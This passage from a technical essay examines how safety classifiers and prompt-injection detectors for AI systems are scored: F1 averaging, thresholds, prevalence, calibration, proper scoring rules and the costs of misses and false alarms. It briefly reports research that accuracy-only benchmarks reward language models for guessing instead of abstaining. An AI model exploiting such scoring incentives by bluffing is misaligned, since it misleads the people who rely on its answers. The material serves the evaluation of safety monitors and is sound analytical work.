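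Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RePolicy*, present a classifier that chooses which safety policy applies to an AI agent's actions and then judges whether they were safe. They compare it with 19 other models on six benchmarks, which together have 7,369 records of agents at work. Their overall score is the equal average of the six F1 scores for unsafe records. The largest benchmark, AgentHazard, has 36% of the records and a sixth of the weight. The table adds an average weighted by the number of records, and a trivial classifier that flags everything:

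| Classifier | Equal average | Weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| RePolicy-4B | 0.882 | 0.925 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.842 | 0.888 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.831 | 0.859 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.811 | 0.824 |
| Flag everything | 0.798 | 0.832 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 0.797 | 0.843 |

Weighting the benchmarks by size puts AgentDoG-4B ahead of GLM-5.1. When the benchmarks are weighted equally, a trivial classifier that flags every record as unsafe beats 16 of the 20 models. It gets a perfect score on AgentHazard, which contains no safe records. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this benchmark cannot measure false alarms. Most records are also unsafe in four of the other five benchmarks. On one of these, OpenAgentSafety, the trivial classifier would score 0.791, higher than any of the 20 models.

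Neither average corrects for this. Including the F1 for safe records in the average, as Fu and Rizoiu do for posts without hate speech, would halve the trivial classifier's score on the five benchmarks that have safe records.

*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) reports both kinds of average for a commercial detector of prompt injections (instructions hidden in text to hijack an AI system) and similar attacks. Over 16 public datasets, the detector's F1 is 0.974 when all samples are pooled and 0.957 when each dataset counts equally. On one dataset of 400 role-playing prompts, though, it scored only 0.746. That low score barely affects the pooled figure because the dataset has 3% of the samples, and strong results on the other datasets mostly hide it in the equal average too.

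### Severity and the worst category

None of these averages takes account of how bad each harm is. An operator can instead choose weights for severity. Suppose one in the worked example considers a self-harm conversation five times as serious as a fraud conversation, and a weapons conversation ten times as serious. The average over the three harms becomes

(1 × 0.745 + 5 × 0.533 + 10 × 0.333) / 16 = 0.42,

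compared with 0.54 for equal weights and 0.68 for weights based on frequency.

A severity-weighted recall is easier to interpret. The three harms have a total severity of 150 × 1 + 40 × 5 + 10 × 10 = 450, of which the classifier correctly labels 120 + 100 + 20 = 240, or 53%. Its ordinary recall on the same conversations is 71%. People will dispute the weights, and a developer could choose weights that make its product look better. But choosing equal weights is also a judgement about severity, and frequency weights depend on which conversations the evaluator happened to collect.

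Reporting the lowest category score avoids having to choose weights. In the worked example, the lowest score is 0.333, for weapons. On AILuminate, Llama Guard 3 8B has a macro-F1 of 0.556 but only 0.384 on non-violent crimes such as fraud. The lowest score is most useful when poor performance in one category can make the whole system fail, for instance because attackers can look for the category the classifier handles worst. The lowest score matters less to a team that uses the classifier only for fraud.

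The lowest category score is also the one most affected by chance. If a classifier has 15 categories and catches exactly 80% of harmful items in each in the long run, a test with 20 such items per category will give a lowest observed recall of about 64% on average. With more categories, the lowest score would tend to fall further. With 500 items per category, it would usually be around 77%. Reports of a worst-category score should therefore include the number of items.

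## How much depends on the threshold and on how common harm is?

An F1 score, and any average built from it, depends on the model, the threshold and how common harm is in the test. Harm is usually far more common in safety benchmarks than in ordinary traffic.

### Picking the better mode for each benchmark

Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers from Alibaba, labels each text safe, controversial or unsafe. A controversial text counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode, so choosing a mode is like choosing between a low and a high threshold. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) gives F1 in both modes on seven English sets of prompts, but its headline average uses whichever mode scored higher on each set. The table shows the 8B model beside PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a rival with only one mode:

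| Prompts | Strict | Loose | Better mode | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9% | 82.8% | 82.8% | 71.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 74.1% |
| Aegis | 91.4% | 76.0% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1% | 82.5% | 86.1% | 86.3% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5% | 97.4% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| HarmBench | 100.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9% | 85.6% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
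| Average | 86.2% | 86.3% | 90.0% | 87.0% |

The 8B model ranks below PolyGuard in either fixed mode but leads it by three points when scored with the better mode each time. Even the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, overtakes PolyGuard this way. Its average rises to 88.1%, from 84.7% in strict mode and 84.6% in loose mode.

The Qwen Team says it reports the better mode because benchmarks follow different policies. Aegis is strict, so treating controversial prompts as unsafe makes sense there, while OpenAI Moderation is more permissive. The team suggests that some policies allow borderline prompts on the assumption that the chatbot will answer them safely, while others are meant to block them before they reach the chatbot. Policies differ less on responses, and the convention makes little difference there. The 8B model averages 83.6% in strict mode, 82.4% in loose mode and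 83.9% with the better mode, and it ranks above every rival in all three cases.

This is a good reason to offer two modes, since a company that knows its own policy can label a sample of its prompts and pick the mode that fits. It does less to justify the ranking, because Qwen3Guard's score on each benchmark was the better of two, while the other models had one score each. In an experiment from the same report, a 4B version trained with only two labels averaged 85.8% on these prompts. The version with three labels averaged 85.6% in strict mode, 85.1% in loose mode and 89.4% with the better mode for each benchmark. The third label therefore raised the average only because the evaluators could choose between modes.

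A fixed mode can also make a classifier look worse than it is. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) tested Qwen3Guard only in strict mode, on six benchmarks. Of 13 classifiers, the 8B model had the highest average area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision over all thresholds. Yet its average F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was 82.8%, behind three others, including the researchers' own LLaDA-Guard. On ToxicChat, its area was 89.8% but its F1 was only 68.9%. It ranked the prompts well, but the 0.5 threshold was a poor fit for that benchmark's policy.

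Evaluators can avoid both problems by choosing a threshold on separate data. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) picks each detector's threshold on a validation set and keeps it fixed for every later test. Goehausen and Sousa list tuning for each dataset and undisclosed thresholds among the common flaws of such evaluations, and they apply one threshold to all 16 of their datasets. When they compare their detector with a rival, however, they set the threshold on each dataset to match the rival's published false-positive rate. They acknowledge that this slightly overstates their detector's F1, because they use the same items to set the threshold and calculate the score.

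### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

Two classifiers with nearly the same F1 can differ greatly in how useful they are to a team with limited time. Ovalle and colleagues compared models at their default settings and then at thresholds that let each one flag at most 5% or 10% of safe items. These are some of their results on user requests:

| Model | F1 at default | Safe requests flagged at default | Harm caught at 5% limit | Harm caught at 10% limit |
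|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 11.6% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 8.6% | 46.6% | 87.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 11.1% | 51.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 7.7% | 66.1% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 76.5% | 4.8% | 66.1% | 74.9% |

DeepSeek and Iris have almost the same F1, but DeepSeek catches far less harm at the 5% limit. It catches much less even than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, whose F1 is 12 points lower.

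This result comes from how the models' scores are distributed. Iris was trained to produce scores. DeepSeek writes out its reasoning and then a verdict, so Ovalle and colleagues derived a score from the probability it gave to the word for a violation. By the time a model has finished reasoning, this probability is usually close to 0 or 1. Harmful requests and false alarms then both score near 1, so a higher threshold cannot separate them.

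The published figures imply that DeepSeek's default verdicts caught 1,291 of the 1,479 harmful requests and wrongly flagged 148 safe ones. The 5% limit allows only 85 false alarms. If flags were dropped at random until 85 false alarms remained, about 57% of the correct flags would also remain, and recall would be 50%. Actual recall was slightly lower, at 46.6%, so DeepSeek's scores did not help in choosing which flags to drop.

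Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found the same problem by running models with and without reasoning. Reasoning generally improved accuracy, but when a fine-tuned Llama model was limited to flagging 1% of safe texts, its recall averaged 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at each word to measure the probability the model gave that the text was unsafe. In one example, this probability rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned about a safe text.

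Reasoning does less harm when a model already makes few false alarms. On one set of questions about COVID-19, where the task was to spot answers that the source documents did not support, a reasoning model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of good answers by default. At the 1% limit, it caught 70.6% of the bad answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. A model's stated numerical confidence is no substitute for the underlying probability. The stated numbers have few distinct values, so many items tie, and at the 1% limit this method caught nothing on several datasets.

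The Iris comparison is the developer's own test, scored under its own policy. To check whether choosing thresholds on the test items mattered, Ovalle and colleagues repeated the comparison with cross-validation. Over 20 random splits, they set the threshold on four fifths of the conversations and scored the rest. No model's detection rate changed by more than 1.2 points, and Iris came first in every split. This largely rules out thresholds that happened to fit the test items as the explanation for Iris's lead, but it doesn't show how the models would compare on conversations from another source.

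A developer also chooses the limit, and that choice can make the same two models look very different or almost identical. Iris leads DeepSeek by 32 points at a 5% limit and by 1.3 points at 10%. A team that can review 10% of safe requests has little reason to prefer Iris on accuracy, though Iris needs about a fifth as much computing power.

### When harm is rare

Recall is calculated only from harmful items and the false-positive rate only from safe ones, so neither changes when the mix of the two changes. Precision combines both groups. If π is the prevalence of harm, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

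precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

In the worked example, the classifier gives some harm label to 79.5% of harmful conversations and 6.25% of safe ones. The table shows what follows at other levels of prevalence, with unanswered conversations counted as unflagged:

| Share of conversations that are harmful | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.7% | 85.6% | 86.6% |
| 20% (the test) | 76.1% | 77.8% | 90.9% |
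| 1% | 11.4% | 19.9% | 93.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 93.7% |

As harm gets rarer, accuracy rises while precision falls sharply. If 1% of conversations were harmful, reviewers would read about nine flagged conversations for each harmful one they found, and at 0.1% they would read about 80. For half of the flagged conversations to be harmful at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.8% at 1% prevalence and to 0.08% at 0.1% prevalence.

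A test needs many safe items to show that a false-positive rate is this low. LLaDA-Guard flagged none of 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections, but that result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.9%. At that rate, a classifier with 79.5% recall would have a precision of only 8% if 0.1% of traffic were harmful. Ordinary prompts are less confusing than these, so the rate on live traffic may well be lower.

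Prevalence can also change which classifier has the higher F1. Nearly half of the requests in the Iris test are harmful. If only 1% were, and each model kept its recall and false-positive rate at its default setting, DeepSeek's F1 would be about 17% and Iris's about 14%, because DeepSeek raises fewer false alarms. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) compared how performance measures rank models. The measures agreed fairly well on 614 datasets, most of them roughly balanced, but often disagreed on the four in which less than 1% of items were positive.

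Siblini and colleagues propose recalculating precision for a chosen reference prevalence, π₀. This means multiplying the number of false positives by

π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π)).

In the worked example, the multiplier is 24.75 at a reference prevalence of 1%, so the 50 false alarms count as 1,237.5. Precision is then 159 / (159 + 1,237.5), or 11.4%, as in the table. On credit-card fraud data, the formula gave nearly the same results as repeatedly removing random items until the data reached the reference prevalence.

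The calculation assumes that the harmful and safe items in the test resemble those in live traffic. Test builders often choose safe items that look harmful, which raises the false-positive rate and makes the estimated precision too low. Harmful items in a test may also be more blatant than those in live traffic, so recall would be lower in use than in the test.

It makes sense to include extra harmful items in a test, since 1,000 random conversations might contain only one. Comparing classifiers by precision or F1 on such a test is also fair if users will see a similar mix. These figures are misleading as forecasts for ordinary traffic. Low precision wastes reviewers' time, but an operator who blocks flagged conversations may care more that 6.25% of safe ones get blocked, however common harm is.

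### Are the probabilities reliable?

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, of the items it calls harmful with 80% confidence, 80% should be harmful. The usual measure is expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

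*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured calibration error for nine safety classifiers. The lowest average error for any classifier was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. The classifiers were mostly overconfident, and several made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. A classifier with a high F1 could still be poorly calibrated. On prompts containing jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into dropping its safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%.

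Newer classifiers still have this problem. Lek and colleagues found average errors ranging from 8.8% for LLaDA-Guard to 25.8% for a small model from IBM. Part of the error comes from differences in policy. Qwen3Guard-8B had an error of 3.2% on one set of responses but 26.9% on OpenAI Moderation, the permissive benchmark where it also had a poor F1 in strict mode.

Calibration also depends on prevalence. Suppose half the items in a test set are harmful, and 90% of the items that a classifier scores at 90% are harmful. If only 1% of live traffic is harmful, and the classifier scores harmful and safe items the same way as before, only about 8% of the items with that score will be harmful. LLaDA-Guard's probabilities rest on the assumption that safe and harmful texts are equally common, so an operator would need to adjust them for ordinary traffic.

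Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant chosen on labelled data, which makes its probabilities less extreme. Liu and colleagues found that it helped when classifying responses, but that contextual calibration worked better for prompts. Contextual calibration estimates a model's bias towards one label from inputs with no real content, and needs no labelled data.

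Temperature scaling improves the probabilities but does not change the order of the items or which ones score above 50%. Accuracy and F1 at that threshold therefore stay the same, as does the share of harm caught at a 5% limit. Scaling could make DeepSeek's scores better calibrated, but it couldn't recover the harmful requests that DeepSeek misses at the 5% limit. Operators who set a threshold on a labelled sample don't need calibrated probabilities, but those who want to interpret a single score or add up many scores do.

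### Counting rare harm

A classifier with recall r and false-positive rate f flags a share of

f + (r − f)π

of all items, where π is the true prevalence. If π is small, this share consists mostly of false alarms. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest deals with this when it estimates what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. If 0.1% of views involve a violation, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. With a recall of 90%, the estimate is then 90% too high. Missed violations matter much less here, because a recall of 90% can lower the estimate by at most a tenth. Pinterest therefore writes its LLM's instructions to minimise false positives, as long as recall stays acceptable.

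If r and f are known, one can solve the formula for the true prevalence:

π = (flagged share − f) / (r − f).

For rare harm, this correction is very sensitive to errors in f. On traffic with 0.1% harm, the classifier in the worked example would flag 6.32% of conversations. The correction recovers the 0.1% if f is measured as exactly 6.25%. If f were measured as 6.0% on a validation sample, the corrected estimate would be 0.44%, and at 6.5% it would be negative. Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected figure and, as a rule of thumb, apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share.

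### Counting values

Values are less rare than most harms, but the threshold still decides how many a classifier finds. Yeste and Rosso used the same classifier with several thresholds on the ValueEval'24 sentences and compared its counts with the expert labels:

| How the thresholds were set | Macro-F1 | Value mentions found, relative to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Default of 0.5 | 0.284 | 39% too few |
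| One threshold, tuned for macro-F1 | 0.335 | 28% too many |
| One threshold per value, tuned for F1 | 0.338 | 30% too many |
| One threshold per value, matched to prevalence | 0.336 | 1% too many |

The last three versions have nearly the same macro-F1, so ranking by macro-F1 can't separate a version that counts accurately from one that overcounts by 30%.

Tuning for F1 leads to overcounting because F1 can improve when a classifier adds labels that are probably wrong. F1 is 2TP divided by the number of predicted labels plus the number of reference labels. Adding a label that has probability p of being right raises the numerator by 2p on average and the denominator by 1, so it improves F1 whenever p is more than half the current F1. Lipton and colleagues proved that the best threshold for a calibrated classifier is half the highest F1 it can reach. With an F1 of 0.335, the best threshold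 is about 0.17, so the classifier labels many sentences that probably do not express the value. Yeste and Rosso's tuned threshold was higher, at 0.23 to 0.29, but only because the raw probabilities in that range were too high.

The researchers set each value's threshold so that the classifier assigned the value as often as the experts did on a separate set of labelled documents. False labels and missed labels then cancel out in the total, but the mistakes in individual sentences remain. How well they cancel depends on how closely new texts resemble the labelled ones. Totals for single languages were off by 16.5% on average and by up to 45%.

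Adding up probabilities avoids the need for a threshold but requires very good calibration. The classifier's raw probabilities had a calibration error of only 1.2%, yet their sum was 14% too high. A typical value appears in about 3% of sentences, so an excess of less than half a percentage point is enough to cause this. Recalibration corrected the total.

### Why differences between groups shrink

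Even when the total is right, comparisons between groups can be wrong. Yeste and Rosso give an example in which a value appears in 14% of sentences in party manifestos and 6% of sentences in news. A classifier finds half of these sentences and wrongly detects the value in 5% of the others. It therefore detects the value in 11.3% of manifesto sentences and 7.7% of news sentences. The average of the two is nearly right, but the measured difference is 3.6 percentage points instead of 8.

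This follows from the formula for the flagged share. If r and f are the same in both groups, the reported shares differ by (r − f) times the true difference, here 0.45 × 8. Matching the thresholds to prevalence makes the errors cancel out in the total, but r − f is still below 1. In Yeste and Rosso's data, the differences between languages in the prevalence-matched counts were about 58% of their true size. With recalibrated probabilities, they were only 37%, even though the total was accurate. These probabilities reflect only what the classifier can recognise in a sentence, so they stay too low where a value is unusually common and too high where it is rare.

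The measured differences between manifestos and news were 96% of their true size, but only because two kinds of error offset each other. The classifier falsely detected a value more often in the genre where that value was more common, which enlarged the differences, while its other errors shrank them. For example, it detected concern for all people in 8.1% of the manifesto sentences without it, compared with 2.8% of such news sentences. A correction that assumes equal error rates in both genres therefore overshoots badly. For this value, it gave a difference of 30.4 points when the true difference was 10.2.

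The best remedy was to label some documents from every group and correct each group's estimate separately. With about 58 labelled documents per language, this method detected 86% of the clear differences between languages, compared with 49% for the prevalence-matched counts. With about 20 per language, it still detected more of them than the counts did, but with about six it did worse than no correction.

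## What does the theory of scoring rules say about these conventions?

Developers keep the versions, prompts and thresholds that score well, so a scoring convention influences which classifiers people end up using. For example, tuning Yeste and Rosso's value classifier for F1 would have made it overcount values. The theory of scoring rules, which grew partly out of weather forecasting, can show which outputs score best under a convention.

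### Why honest probabilities do best

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports probability q. A scoring rule assigns a penalty based on q and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The rule is proper if reporting q = p gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher one. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) describes a proper rule as one that encourages honesty.

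The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the average of (q − y)² over all items. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not, so the forecaster expects

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the term before it is zero only when q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. If a conversation has a 70% chance of being harmful, reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, reporting 50% gives 0.25, and reporting 100% gives 0.30.

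A small change to the formula can remove this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and y, the honest report of 70% would receive an average penalty of 0.42 and a report of 100% only 0.30, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

Accuracy falls between these two cases. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes it as proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of 50% a probability lies. A classifier that reports 99% when the true probability is 51% has the same expected accuracy as one that reports 51%. Accuracy therefore could not have revealed the overconfidence that Liu and colleagues found in safety classifiers.

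### What the lenient conventions reward

Under any-match credit, the expected score of an answer is the probability that at least one of its labels is in the reference set. Adding a label can raise this probability but never lower it, so the best answer is to list every label. Suppose a text expresses exactly one of three values, with probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%. The expected scores are:

| Values listed | Any match | Dice | Jaccard | Exact match |
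|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most likely one | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| The two most likely | 85.0% | 56.7% | 42.5% | 0% |
| All three | 100% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 0% |

Here the other three scores favour a single label. Exact match has a different bias, because it rewards naming the most likely set even when that set is a poor summary. If each of ten rules independently has a 40% chance of being broken, the most likely set is empty, so the best answer under exact match is "no violations", even though a conversation breaks four rules on average.

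An evaluator can avoid both problems by asking for a probability for each label and adding up the Brier scores. In the example with three values, honest probabilities give an expected total of 0.56. The expected total is 0.80 if the classifier assigns a probability of 1 to the most likely value and 0 to the others, and 2.00 if it assigns 1 to all three.

Brier scores for rare labels look deceptively good. If a value appears in 3% of sentences, always reporting 3% gives a score of 0.029, which is close to a perfect zero. Flores and colleagues recommend a skill score for this reason:

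skill = 1 − Brier score / (π(1 − π)),

where π is the prevalence. Always reporting the prevalence has a skill of 0, and perfect forecasts have a skill of 1. For the rare value, a Brier score of 0.025 amounts to a skill of only 14%.

A classifier's expected selective accuracy is its average probability of being right on the items it answers, so it can raise this score by skipping the items it is least sure of. If its probabilities of being right on five items are 99%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, it can expect 79.8% by answering all five, 94.5% by answering the surest two and 99% by answering only the surest. Requiring a minimum coverage limits this inflation, but the classifier then gets its highest expected score by answering exactly the minimum number of items.

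Counting unanswered items as wrong has the opposite fault. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores zero, so a classifier gets the best expected score by never abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes this argument about language models. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that accuracy-based tests reward unwarranted guessing.

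### A fair price for abstaining

The remedy in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is to choose a confidence level t and state it in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error earns −t/(1 − t). An answer with probability p of being right then earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. An error costs 1 point if t is 50%, 3 points if it is 75% and 9 points if it is 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

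In the worked example, the classifier labels 862 conversations correctly and 89 wrongly, and leaves 49 unanswered. Compare it again with the rival that answers all 1,000 and gets 890 right:

| t | Penalty for an error | Classifier | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.862 | 0.890 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.595 | 0.560 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.061 | −0.100 |

The rival has 28 more right answers and 21 more wrong ones, so it scores higher as long as t is below 28/49, or 57%. Which classifier is better therefore depends on how bad a wrong label is compared with no label.

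*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) uses an equivalent scale on which a correct answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and an abstention earns t. On this scale, counting unanswered items as wrong sets t to zero, and dropping them in effect sets t to the classifier's own selective accuracy, which is 0.906 in the worked example.

The threshold t is closely related to Chow's rule, a 1970 result about when a classifier should decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for an error and d for an abstention, the classifier should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below d, which means its confidence is above t = 1 − d. With two labels and d = 0.2, the classifier flags an item if the probability of harm is above 80%, clears it if the probability is below 20%, and abstains in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the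 rule does not require exact probabilities. In this example, the classifier flags the item whether the probability is 88% or 96%.

Telling a language model about the scoring rule may not make it follow the rule. Moon gave factual questions to 12 versions of small open models. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, however, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt stated the probability that an answer was correct.

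Software outside the model can instead apply the threshold by comparing an estimated probability with t. Abstentions then can't fall as t rises, but the estimates have to be calibrated. When Moon calibrated them on one set of questions and used them on another, this method did worse at a 75% threshold than adding the line about abstaining. These were questions of fact, so an LLM judge that labels harm might behave differently. Still, an evaluator who states a threshold in a judge's prompt should check that changing the threshold changes what the judge does.

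### What false alarms and misses cost

Neither Chow's rule nor the abstention score distinguishes between kinds of error. Flores and colleagues distinguish them with a model that dates back to a 1922 paper on weather warnings. Acting on a warning has a cost c (which stood for coverage earlier), whether or not the danger is real, and failing to act on a real danger has a cost of 1. Even a perfect classifier would incur c for each harmful item, so a miss adds only 1 − c to the cost of the best possible decision, and a false alarm adds c.

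Regret is the average of these extra costs over all N items:

regret = (c × FP + (1 − c) × FN) / N.

Suppose a false alarm has a regret of c and a miss has a regret of 1 − c. If an item has probability p of being harmful, flagging it has an expected regret of c(1 − p), and leaving it alone has an expected regret of (1 − c)p. Flagging is better when p is above c, so c is also the best threshold for a calibrated classifier. Accuracy corresponds to c = 1/2, where both errors are equally bad.

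Suppose the classifier in the worked example only has to tell harmful conversations from safe ones, and unanswered conversations count as errors. It then has 80 false alarms and 41 misses. The table compares its regret with two trivial policies:

| c | A miss, compared with a false alarm | Classifier | Flag everything | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Equally bad | 0.061 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
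| 0.1 | 9 times as bad | 0.045 | 0.080 | 0.180 |
| 0.02 | 49 times as bad | 0.042 | 0.016 | 0.196 |

The classifier is useful at c = 0.1, but at c = 0.02 the operator would do better to flag everything. Flagging everything becomes the better choice once a miss is about 18 times as bad as a false alarm, which the operator could not tell from the accuracy of 87.9%.

The tipping point depends heavily on prevalence. If only 1% of conversations were harmful and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, flagging everything would be better than using the classifier only if a miss were more than about 435 times as bad as a false alarm. However, using the classifier would be better than flagging nothing only if a miss were at least 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

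Medical researchers usually express the same comparison as net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × c/(1 − c).

At c = 0.1, the classifier's net benefit is 0.150, which makes it as useful as one that catches 150 harmful conversations per 1,000 with no false alarms. Flagging every conversation has a net benefit of 0.111. For any given c, net benefit and regret rank classifiers in the same order.

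Few machine-learning papers evaluate classifiers this way. In Flores and colleagues' survey, about 56% of ICML papers and 61% of FAccT papers with yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% used proper scoring rules. At the third conference, on health, 79% reported AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The researchers themselves checked only a handful of the papers.

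### The costs hidden in F1

Lipton and colleagues proved that the best F1 threshold for a calibrated classifier is half of its best F1, so choosing a threshold by F1 implies how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If the best F1 is 90%, the threshold is 45%, which is right if a miss is 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. The value classifier's threshold of about 17% is right if a miss is five times as bad. This ratio depends on how well the classifier performs, even though performance has nothing to do with how much harm a mistake does. Rare labels usually have the lowest F1, so they get the lowest thresholds and the most false labels.

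The best decision about one item for maximizing F1 also depends on the other items in the test. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% chance of being positive. A classifier should flag it if every other item is less likely to be positive. If the others all have a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 67%, and the classifier should not flag the item because 10% is far below the threshold of 33%. Under a proper scoring rule, the best report for an item is always its own probability.

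Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, show how badly F1 can mislead when misses are serious. They consider four hypothetical tests for a cancer that 20% of patients have. Doctors would do a biopsy if the risk were at least 5% to 10%, so the table uses c = 0.05:

| Policy | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
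| Specific test | 60% | 10% | 60% | 0.116 |
| Sensitive test | 90% | 40% | 51% | 0.163 |
| Highly sensitive test | 95% | 50% | 48% | 0.169 |
| Extremely sensitive test | 99% | 53% | 48% | 0.176 |
| Biopsy for everyone | 100% | 100% | 33% | 0.158 |

The test with the highest F1 has the lowest net benefit, and is worse than giving everyone a biopsy. Some researchers use versions of F1 that give recall more weight, but Assel and Vickers found no fixed weight that works reliably. One version, F3, ranks the four tests correctly at 20% prevalence, but at 12.5% prevalence and c = 0.1 it scores the extremely sensitive test above the sensitive one, which has a higher net benefit.

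### Averaging over all costs

A developer who sells a classifier to many operators can't know each one's costs. The Brier score provides an average over them. Suppose each operator sets the threshold equal to its own c, and all values of c from 0 to 1 are equally common. A harmful item with score q gets missed by the operators whose c is above q. Since each of them loses 1 − c, the average loss is (1 − q)²/2. A safe item with score q sets off a false alarm for the operators whose c is below q, and the average loss is q²/2. Both are exactly half of the item's Brier score, so the Brier score is twice the average regret. (A theorem in the main text of Flores and colleagues' paper leaves out the factor of two, but their proof includes it, and it doesn't affect rankings.)

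Log loss, another strictly proper rule, is an average that gives far more weight to operators who consider one kind of error much worse than the other. It may be better for scoring classifiers that detect dangerous misuse, since the Brier score gives only 1% of its weight to operators who consider a miss more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

The weakness of such averages is that they include values of c that nobody has. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, illustrate this with an example in which missing a disease is much worse than treating a healthy patient. The prevalence is again 20%. A test with 95% recall that wrongly flags half of the healthy patients has a Brier score of 0.41, while declaring everyone healthy scores 0.20. Lower is better, so the Brier score ranks declaring everyone healthy above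 the test, although doing so misses every case. But at c = 0.05, the test has a net benefit of 0.169, while declaring everyone healthy has a net benefit of zero.

Flores and colleagues accept the criticism but still average, using a bounded Brier score that covers only a plausible range of costs. The evaluator moves every prediction outside the range to its nearest end, because differences beyond either end would not change anyone's decision. In a rerun of the medical example with c between 0.05 and 0.20, the sensitive test scored 0.12 and declaring everyone healthy scored 0.35. In a study of four models that predict breast cancer, the model with by far the worst ordinary Brier score had the best bounded score over the range of 1.66% to 3% risk, where guidelines disagree about offering preventive treatment.

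Someone still has to choose the range of c, and that choice can change whether the classifier has lower regret than flagging everything. When a classifier's labels are fixed, its regret is linear in c, so its average regret over a range equals its regret at the midpoint. For c between 0.02 and 0.10, the classifier in the worked example has an average regret of 0.043, compared with 0.048 for flagging everything. For c between 0.01 and 0.05, the classifier's average is 0.042, and flagging everything is better at 0.024.

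I would expect operators to disagree about such a range more than doctors do, because the

 harms range from spam to weapons and have no shared guidelines. An evaluator can at least publish the regret at several costs and let each operator read off the relevant one.

### Classifiers that return only a label

Many safety classifiers return a label without a probability. Computing a Brier score for them means treating each label as a forecast of 0% or 100%, and Assel and colleagues show that the score then equals the share of wrong labels. Although the Brier score averages over all relative weights of false positives and false negatives, for these classifiers it gives no information beyond accuracy.

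It is more informative to work out how often each output turns out to be harmful. Assel and colleagues do this for positive and negative test results, and the same method works for unanswered items. In the worked example:

| Output | Conversations | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harm label | 209 | 159 | 76.1% |
| Unanswered | 49 | 19 | 38.8% |
| Safe | 742 | 22 | 3.0% |

An operator should flag every group whose share of harmful conversations is above c. At c = 0.1, that means flagging the unanswered conversations as well as those labelled harmful. At c = 0.02, even the group labelled safe is above the threshold, which is why flagging everything did best.

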